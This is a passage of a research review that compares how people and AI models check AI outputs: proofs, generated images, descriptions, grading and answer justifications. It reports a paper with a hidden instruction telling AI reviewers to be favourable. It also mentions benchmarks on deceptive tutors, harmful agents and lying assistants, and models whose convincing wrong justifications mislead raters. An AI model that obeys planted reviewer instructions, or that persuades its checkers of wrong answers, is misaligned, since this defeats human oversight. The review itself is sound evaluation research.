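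A few days later, Guan announced that the proof contained an error the two of them did not know how to fix. They removed the main claim and kept the rest of the paper. Google later disclosed, in a collection of case studies that Guan and Yogev contributed to, that its model Gemini had found the error. The prompt had the model review the paper, criticise its own review, and then repeat the cycle.

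This is good evidence that a model can find a serious flaw in research-level work, because the paper's authors had missed it and then accepted the finding. But it doesn't show how often models do so. Google chose which cases to publish, and it has not released the model version or the full prompt. Gemini also raised less relevant points, and zkSecurity could not tell from Google's account whether any of its objections were false. The human readers had only had the paper for a few days, and nobody knows how many of them worked through the whole proof.

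Authors can also try to manipulate a model that reviews their paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction for any AI reviewer to be favourable, hidden in a figure in tiny text the same colour as the graph. A person found the instruction, and the publisher retracted the paper.

### What a proof checker settles

Proof checkers such as Lean avoid many of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's judgement of the argument. A person or a model first writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean would have rejected DeepSeek-R1's reversed inequality however well the surrounding text was written. It also rejects proofs with minor gaps, so nobody has to decide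 whether a proof deserves 5 points or 6.

The drawback of formal verification is that somebody has to produce a formal version of the proof. In mid-2025, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, the best openly available model for formal proofs solved under 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of the ones they tested in ordinary language. Models have since become much better at writing Lean.

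Lean does not check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Small conventions can change the meaning. For example, Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A statement about differences may then be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic, or the other way round. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is provable, because there are none.

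Such mistakes are common. An audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems reported 4,833 findings, including false statements, empty theorems and unreliable axioms, all of which had passed the machine check. The figure comes from a Chinese news article about a dispute over one of OpenAI's results, *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026).

The result concerned the Connes rigidity conjecture. A group is a structure that describes symmetries. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. The conjecture rules this out for groups that meet two technical conditions. OpenAI's model produced two different groups with the same algebra, and Lean accepted the model's 37,000 lines of code. The next day, the researcher J. L. Nielsen replied that one of the groups, as OpenAI describes it, does not meet the conditions. Nielsen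 suggested three explanations: the code may define a condition differently from the textbooks, the proof may cover only part of the group, or the group in the code may not be the one OpenAI describes.

Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and that code compiled too. Unless one side relies on an extra assumption, both can compile only if they describe different objects. Whether or not Nielsen is right, more machine checking of the same code can't resolve the dispute. Someone has to compare the formal definitions with the ones mathematicians use. This takes much less time than checking 37,000 lines of argument, but it requires knowing the field. More generally, the mathematician Terence Tao, whom 梦晨 cites, says verification shows that the formal statement holds but not that it matches what was intended, so it can't simply replace human review.

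### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned in its notes that some results had been verified more than others, and that some of the results without a formal version might contain errors.

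Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after their release because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A complete Lean proof could not have contained it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions.

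It is unclear whether a person or a model caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics papers, so the case can't be counted in favour of either kind of checker. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) doesn't identify who or what found the error. It reports only a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly, and withdraws papers it can't repair.

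Three withdrawals in 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but it reflects a single day of checking, too little time for anyone to read hundreds of research papers closely. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. He was not surprised that one mistake led to three withdrawals. When a model builds new results on its own earlier ones, an error that a checker misses in the first paper can invalidate every paper that depends on it.

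## Finding errors in images and image descriptions

Whether people are better than models at checking pictures depends on the task, even though nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice at looking at things. A checker may have to tell a generated picture from a photograph, find what is wrong with a generated picture, or decide whether a description matches a picture. Models have progressed at very different rates on these tasks, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

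### Photographs and generated pictures

In Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz, players judge 15 pictures, one at a time, as real or AI-generated. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by some 12,500 people in a week of August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time. About two-thirds of the pictures they saw were AI-generated, so anyone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68%.

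Players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes. They were wrong more often than right about fakes in which a model had replaced a single object in a real photograph, and about fake faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator whose output resembles amateur snapshots. But the three pictures that misled the most players were genuine photographs with unusual light or colours.

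Other studies give quite different figures, partly because the researchers chose pictures differently. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult cases, and they scored 54%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of participants correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs. The researchers had picked the most convincing generated pictures from more than 3,000 attempts. When they later generated new pictures from some of the same prompts and kept them all, 84% of the new ones were easier to detect than the original pick. A fraudster would also pick carefully, so the selected pictures are probably a better guide to how well people detect deliberate deception.

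Generators have improved since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with pictures that four successive systems produced from the same prompt and concludes that generated content has become harder to tell from real content.

### What trained detectors measure

A detector is a program trained on many real and generated pictures to tell them apart. Roca and colleagues report that a detector their team was developing correctly classified more than 95% of both kinds, far better than the players did.

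Detectors and people rely on different evidence. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found no significant overlap between the parts of a picture that people selected and the parts that most strongly activated a detector. People concentrated on distinct objects, and many gave only a general impression as their reason. The detector responded mainly to fine detail and the edges of objects.

Generators can leave regular patterns in an image's fine detail, meaning the small changes in brightness and colour from one pixel to the next. These patterns are too faint to see, but a program can measure them. They are also easy to damage, because compressing a picture for the web discards much of its finest detail and resizing it recalculates the pixels. Kamali and colleagues describe one earlier study in which cropping and compression brought detectors close to random guessing, and another in which similar changes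 lowered accuracy only from 90% to 85%.

The patterns also depend on the generator. Detectors trained on GAN pictures tend to fail on pictures from diffusion models such as Midjourney, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. A sixth finger, by contrast, is a clue whichever generator made the picture, but newer generators make this mistake less often.

### Photographs submitted as evidence

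Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people, general-purpose models and trained detectors on the same pictures. They collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a prompt to recreate each one, and six recent generators produced a picture from every prompt. The 136 human participants, who had no forensic training, judged 20 pictures each, half of them real. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) and three detectors judged all 1,400. The table shows how often each gave the right verdict:

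| Source of the picture | People | Average of four models | Best of three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64% | 100% | at least 97.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% | 15% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% | 11% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% | 11% |

The detectors date from 2020 to 2023, and none had been trained on images from the generators tested. Tan and colleagues also used a fixed cutoff, and a lower one might have caught more fakes but raised more false alarms. Still, anyone using one of these detectors at its default settings would have missed nearly every fake.

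People did slightly better than chance on the two hardest generators, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance. People flagged about half of the fakes but only 36% of the real photographs. If they could not tell the difference at all, the two rates would have been about the same.

People's errors correlated weakly with any one model's (0.26–0.34), while the models' errors correlated strongly with one another's (0.66–0.84). People were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, most models were right and people wrong on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. A method that always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would score about ten percentage points higher than people alone. These shares favour people because most of the pictures were fake and the models' only mistakes were missed fakes.

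In an ordinary dispute, most photographs are probably genuine. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000, of which 50 are fake. At the study's average rates, a model would catch 22 of the fakes and reject no genuine photographs. A person would catch 33 but also reject 340 genuine ones.

Everyday knowledge helped people judge some pictures. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, and a participant objected that nobody would serve them together. All four models called the picture real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural lighting and textures. But people also mistook 51% of the genuine receipts for fakes, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash did better on receipts than on any other category.

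Routing by confidence, which worked for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, would fail with these models because they were less accurate when they reported higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of pictures when its confidence was 5 out of 7, but on only 29% when it was 7. The models' answers were still informative when Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into one score for how fake a picture looked. By this score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Its main weakness was that it called a picture fake only when the evidence was very strong.

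### Portraits

The best models now detect AI-generated portraits better than the average adult. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the task that 1,667 adults had done for *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). People and models saw four labelled examples, then judged portraits one at a time. The models' test had 66 photographs and 132 versions of the same faces generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

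The adults were right 85% of the time on average, but accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat the youngest group. Four weeks later, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with real and generated portraits weighted equally. It missed 17 generated portraits and wrongly flagged one photograph. Claude Fable 5 missed no generated portraits but wrongly flagged 15 photographs, scoring 88.6%.

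A standard measure called sensitivity separates the ability to tell two kinds of picture apart from a tendency to favour one answer:

sensitivity (d′) = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of photographs that the checker flags, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With a small correction to avoid infinite values, GPT-5.6 Sol's sensitivity was 1.12 + 2.01 = 3.13 and Claude Fable 5's was 2.67 + 0.73 = 3.40, compared with about 2.3 for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 was better at telling the pictures apart, but its accuracy suffered because it labelled too many real portraits as generated. With a balanced threshold, the same sensitivity would give an accuracy of about 96%, if the normal curve describes the data well.

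Other models were much more biased toward one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 32% of the photographs as real, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly all of them but identified only 18% of the generated portraits. People of every age showed little bias toward either answer.

Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-235B. Averaged over real and generated pictures, it scored 66% on the evidence photographs, with no examples, and 87% on the portraits, with four. The examples may have helped, but the portraits came from older generators and may have been easier. The choice of examples did matter for some models. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different examples, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, partly because some models vary from run to run even with the same examples. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over five sets of examples but scored 84.5% with one of them.

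The result has two caveats. The portraits had been online since August 2025, in files whose arrangement revealed which were generated, so newer models may have been trained on them. The human scores are for individuals, and a panel might have done better.

A human checker could not safely rely on the models' explanations either. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, it was more likely than usual to be right about a generated portrait but far more likely to be wrong about a photograph. The models seem to have given this reason to justify any answer of "AI", whether or not the skin was unusual.

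### Which defects people notice

Finding the mistakes in a picture is a separate task from judging whether it was generated, because a picture can look generated without containing any particular mistake. Kamali and colleagues sorted the defects in generated pictures of people into five classes. They labelled the 218 generated pictures that participants had identified as generated less than 80% of the time, and used GPT-3.5 to sort participants' comments on why a picture looked generated.

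| Class of defect | Examples | Harder pictures with this defect | Comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51% | 61% |
| Style | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 39% | 30% |
| Function | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket, garbled lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Physics | Shadows in conflicting directions, a wrong reflection | 9% | 15% |
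| Society and culture | Swimwear at a funeral, a uniform with misplaced flags | 6% | 4% |

The comments also cover easier pictures, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. Even so, people mentioned functional defects only about a third as often as anatomical ones, although functional defects were the most common class in the harder pictures. Many functional defects are outside the picture's main subject, and recognising them may require familiarity with the object, such as knowing how a guitar's strings should look.

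Such defects also take time to find. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each picture stayed on the screen. Accuracy on generated pictures rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five and 82% after twenty, but on real photographs it stopped improving at about five seconds. With unlimited time, accuracy was 18 points higher than with one second for the harder pictures with functional defects, and 11 points higher for anatomical and stylistic defects.

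In Tan and colleagues' study, the slowest fifth of human verdicts were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%. This doesn't contradict the benefit of a longer look, because participants chose their own pace and probably spent longest on the pictures they found hardest.

### Whether models can locate the defect

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, tested whether models that report a defect can also say where and what it is. They collected 475 generated pictures, each with one conspicuous defect, and wrote four multiple-choice questions about each. The questions were whether the picture has a defect, which part of the scene contains it, which of several boxes surrounds it, and which description fits it. The researchers also tested 356 real photographs for false alarms. These are the results for three human raters and four of the 20 models:

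| Checker | Defect reported | All four answers right | Real photographs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 33% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 2% | 100% |

The human scores are nearly perfect partly because the researchers kept only defects that people could easily see and describe. The models still did poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed almost every defect but also reported one in half of the real photographs, so a report from it is weak evidence of a defect. The cautious models avoided false alarms mostly because they reported few defects at all, and so they missed real ones.

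Some of this weakness comes from how people use the models. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into separate checks for defects such as deformed hands and missing legs. For each check, the system zooms in on every person and shows the model ten labelled examples. This raised F1 by at least 45% over the same model without help, and a few hundred labelled pictures were enough for good results. Burgess and colleagues also had models write instructions for the checks. Most of these told the checker to report a defect only when confident, which made an already overcautious checker worse.

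### Errors in descriptions

Checking a description against a picture means judging whether they match and how much any mismatch matters. In a June 2025 experiment on the second question, people and models rated image descriptions with a deliberate error in a person's age, gender, type of clothing or clothing colour. People treated gender and colour errors as severe, and judged clothing errors more harshly when they could see the picture. Most models penalised gender errors heavily but colour errors lightly.

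DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images, gave the severity ratings closest to people's. A model can therefore match human judgments of which errors are serious without checking the description against the image, so similar ratings are poor evidence that it can find the errors.

### Counting, position and overlap

A checker often has to count objects, judge where they are or read lettering to find errors. In 2024, the best models often failed even very simple versions of these tasks. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions that people find easy, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross and which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58% accuracy. Their image-processing components had captured enough information to answer, but their language components failed to turn it into correct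 answers.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models in September 2026 on 55 benchmarks, including the 2024 questions. The human scores come from earlier reports on the benchmarks, so people and models were not always tested under the same conditions.

| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models |
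|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.0 | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 |
| Position and layout in flat images | 95.8 | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 |
| Space in three dimensions or several views | 94.1 | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 |
| Telling fine details apart | 96.5 | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 |

People no longer have an advantage in reading text, and all six models beat the human score on documents and charts. GPT-6 Astra has also caught up with people at judging position in flat images. A person is therefore no longer the obvious choice to check what a sign in a picture says or whether a cup is to the left of a plate. People are still better at counting, recognition and spotting fine visual differences. Their lead is even larger in pathology, where they scored 82.0 and the best model scored 23.8. Models could often find the cell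 nuclei on a slide but had trouble telling the types apart.

People outperform models by much more on harder counting tasks. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), 20 people counted objects in 104 short videos and gave exactly the right number 90.8% of the time. The worst person scored 71.2%, while the best models scored 26.9%. The most common human answer was right for every video. The comparison favours people somewhat, since they could watch for as long as they liked, while the models processed ten frames in a single pass.

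Models also do very badly on tasks that require looking back at a picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 85 realistic pictures with tasks such as counting separate patches of grassland or following a tangled rope past a series of labels. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and more reasoning barely helped. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it got 79.3 on position and layout in Rasheed and colleagues' tests, so a model that does well on short spatial questions can still do badly on a long visual search. GPT-6 Astra came out after this test and may do better.

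Software tools help with part of the problem. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues let coding agents write and run their own image-analysis programs, the agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the tasks. The programs were unreliable on realistic pictures, and the agents often failed to notice when one had gone wrong. To notice, they would have had to check the program's answer against the picture, which takes the same careful looking that the models lacked.

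## Wrong answers that look right to people

People checking an answer can miss an error even when they have all the information they need to find it. The name attached to the answer, its tone and the explanation that comes with it can each make a wrong answer look right.

### Unfair marks with an AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers across Greece one piece of student work in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10. To test the effect of a label, the survey randomly attributed the mark to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The student had answered five parts, and a list showed which were right. For about half of the teachers, four parts were right, so the fair mark was 8, making the 5 too harsh. For the others, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2, making the 5 too lenient. The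 teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one, in either direction:

| The mark of 5 was | Gap, human label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label, after adjusting for each teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together,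 the two effects did differ significantly.

The wrong mark itself may have mattered more than the label saying who had supposedly given it. A teacher who kept the 5 would have left a gap of 3 points. On average, teachers left about half of that gap in the harsh case and about 60% in the lenient case, regardless of the label. No group graded the same work without seeing a mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the 5 from that of teachers' own ideas of a fair grade. Because the list made the fair mark easy to work out, the experiment is also better evidence of teachers' willingness to overrule a grader than of their ability to find a mistake.

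Goulas and colleagues explain the result by the AI's perceived competence and responsibility. They suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence, so they let a strict AI mark stand but discount a lenient one. In their analysis of the harsh marks, perceived competence accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two factors overlap.

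This explanation is much less certain than the effect. Teachers rated the grader only after entering their own mark, so those who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader highly to justify their decision. The paper also contradicts itself about the harsh case. It says in one place that teachers thought the human graders were more able, and in another that the AI label raised perceived ability.

The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these group differences could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that familiarity with technology makes someone a more sceptical checker.

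### Confident wording

Tone can also hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, but the crowd workers reported more in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the errors, so their labels are not an independent standard. The models are also now old.

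The crowd workers' general impressions of an answer also affected their judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a model's answer to a different question. The researchers had told the workers to judge whether statements were true regardless of the question, but the workers still marked these irrelevant answers as less factual.

People also rated more assertive answers higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Training a model on human approval can therefore make its wrong answers harder for people to spot.

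### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

An explanation gives the checker something to examine, but it can also argue for a false conclusion. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Half of the claims were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly:

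| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Explanations and passages were about equally useful on average, and the explanations were much faster to read. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. DeepMind later found the same kind of over-reliance in a fact-checking experiment with a better model.

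Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the model is right. If its accuracy is p, the expected scores from the table are equal when

87p + 35(1 − p) = 79p + 54(1 − p)

This gives a break-even p of about 70%, and ChatGPT was slightly above that, with 78% of the claims right. Explanations would seem to be the better choice with a more accurate model, but only if people stay as good at noticing its mistakes.

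Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone. Warnings may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. Participants reported this from memory, so the figures don't measure how many errors either group caught.

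### Whether a justification makes an answer checkable

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater, who may be a person or another model, judges some answers alone and some with the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly without the justification. Their measure, balanced verifiability, is the average of the four groups' scores:

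v = ¼ × (A + B + C + D)

Here, A to D are the shares of correct verdicts in each group once the rater has the justification. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers, so v is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

Nineteen university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English judged answers to competition-style problems without scratch paper or a calculator. Half of the 40 answers in the study were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it, a difference of only four verdicts out of 152 in each condition. There is therefore no sign that the justifications helped these students, but the study is too small to show that they did harm.

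Three small models judged the same 40 answers. Without a justification, they averaged 55% when they had to reply immediately and 85% when they could reason briefly first. With a justification, they scored 84.8% without reasoning and 90.8% with it. Justifications thus helped the models most when, unlike the students, they had no chance to work on the problem themselves.

Zhu and colleagues then used the three models as raters on a much larger scale, to find out whether more accurate models give more checkable justifications. Mostly they don't. These are results for four of the seven models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

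| Model that wrote the answers | Answers right | Wrong answers rejected, if raters had accepted them without the justification | Wrong answers rejected, if raters had also rejected them without it | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 60% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Grok 4 | 93% | 7% | 50% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 7% | 26% | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 22% | 43% | 0.64 |

Raters recognised most of the right answers from every model, so almost all of the difference comes from the wrong ones. When raters had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 shown without its justification, they accepted it about three-quarters of the time once they saw the justification.

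Persuasive writing is only one possible reason. The raters could reason before judging an answer alone but had to reply at once when they saw the justification, so some of the reversals may come from the lack of reasoning. An accurate model's few remaining mistakes also tend to be on harder problems, and some may be errors in the answer key. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick, which on a set of competition problems answered 90% correctly and had the most checkable justifications of the seven models.

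The evidence that stronger models are harder to check comes from model raters, not people. Students and models agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.5) on the 40 answers in the human study. If the pattern also holds for people, they would catch a smaller share of a model's errors as its accuracy rose, so higher accuracy would not make its explanations safe to rely on.

Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. Removing repetition and filler lowered v on the arithmetic problems by 0.06 to 0.08. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

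Adding new information did help. For mathematics, a model compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised v by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the justification, and visible notes marked those it found false or could not verify, which raised v by 0.03 to 0.09. Readers of these notes rely on the accuracy of a second model, whose errors can also mislead them.

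### Style and length with model judges

Using model judges does not avoid these effects. Wrong justifications misled the raters in Zhu and colleagues' study, and model judges have biases of their own, including a preference for their own outputs. Some are stronger than the human biases.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared people and models on the same 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges preferred it 73–97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, 53% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few for precise rates, but the highest model rates are far above the human average.

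Soumik also tested the judges on pairs in which one answer was nearly three times as long but added nothing of substance. The bias score is the share of pairs on which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
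| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Not all model judges, therefore, prefer longer answers. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. People did not judge the length pairs, so these scores can't be compared with any human bias toward longer answers.

The University of Cambridge (2026) describes a study of essay marking in which all the AI markers, unlike human examiners, gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. The AI markers also tended to undervalue the best essays and overvalue the worst.

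Better instructions can reduce these problems. Soumik had model judges score several criteria, reason step by step, and judge each pair twice with the order reversed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. But people's preferences are also sensitive to tone, so closer agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean a judge finds more errors.

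### Labels and reputations with model judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers out of 10, with and without cues unrelated to the answers' content. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much smaller effects overall.

Individual cues could matter more. Llama 3.1 8B took off 1.56 points when a note reported that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, but it also took off about 0.46 when the note reported that most had found it helpful. It added 0.78 when the answer was described as carefully revised. Lowering the score after a bad report is defensible, because a genuine report from earlier reviewers would be evidence about the answer, but lowering it after a good report is harder to defend.

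Xu and colleagues had people rate only changes in wordiness and tone, and the raters found the quality unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B still deducted 0.60 points for one of the changes in wordiness. The study doesn't show whether the notes about other reviewers would have swayed people.

A direct comparison of people and models on labels comes from literature. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 retellings of one short story by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each in a different style, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. For each pair, 556 people and 13 models chose the passage that better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's:

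| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The models' bias remained when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't explain it.

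Literary style has no correct answer to check against, so a changed preference is not a missed error. The effect of authorship labels on people may also depend on the task. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories with a human label, an AI label or none, and the labels made no reliable difference. The Greek teachers were more willing to accept a harsh mark from an AI, whereas Haverals and Martin's participants thought less of a passage with an AI label. People may trust a machine to apply a marking scheme strictly but still doubt that it can write well.

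## People and models judging the same items across many tasks

The experiments described so far mostly cover one kind of material each, and they differ in their raters, models and scoring. If people do better in one than in another, the task may suit them, or the researchers may have recruited better raters. Two studies from 2026 reduce this problem by giving many kinds of task to similar pools of raters and the same few models. The October study, by Shi and colleagues, which defined opportunity and risk, extends the one from May and shares several of its researchers. Rishub Jain directed both, and in both the researchers tried to repeat the gain from routing that Jain and colleagues had found in fact-checking.

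People and models judge what an AI did in only some of the tasks. In the rest, they answer the same question separately. Those tasks are still relevant to checking AI outputs, because someone who can find the right answer can usually recognise a wrong one. But the tasks don't test whether a persuasive wrong answer would have misled that person.

### A large lead for the model in May

The May study drew 1,886 items from nine sources. The researchers recruited 420 Prolific workers with experience in evaluating AI and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The workers could search the web and consult other AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. The human verdict on each item was the majority answer of three people.

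The main results cover 952 test items from eight of the sources. The ninth was a set of factual questions that left almost no room for improvement, with accuracy above 98%. The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracies:

| Task | Items | People right | GPT-5-mini right | Only people right | Only model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69% | 87% | 11 | 42 |
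| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 61% | 81% | 16 | 51 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 232 | 30% | 62% | 16 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44% | 68% | 9 | 30 |
| Specialist academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 13% | 19% | 5 | 11 |
| Chats with a tutor that may have a secret goal (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83% | 82% | 7 | 6 |
| Records of agents that may be doing harm (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42% | 58% | 14 | 24 |
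| Chats with an assistant that may be lying (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73% | 82% | 7 | 12 |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 85 | 266 |

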